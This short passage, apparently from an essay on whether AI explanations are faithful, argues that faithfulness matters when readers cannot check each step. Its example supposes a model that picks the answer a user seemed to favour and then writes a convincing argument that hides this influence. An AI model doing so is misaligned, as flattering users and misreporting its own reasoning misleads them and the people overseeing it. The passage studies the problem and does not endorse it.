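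The explanation does not have to be faithful for this use. A reader who can verify every step of an argument has good reason to accept its conclusion, however the text was produced. Faithfulness matters when the reader cannot verify the steps or needs to know what else influenced the answer. For example, a model that picks an answer because the user seemed to favour it may be able to write a reasonable argument for it. Checking that argument will not reveal that the model would have argued for a different answer if the user had favoured that one.
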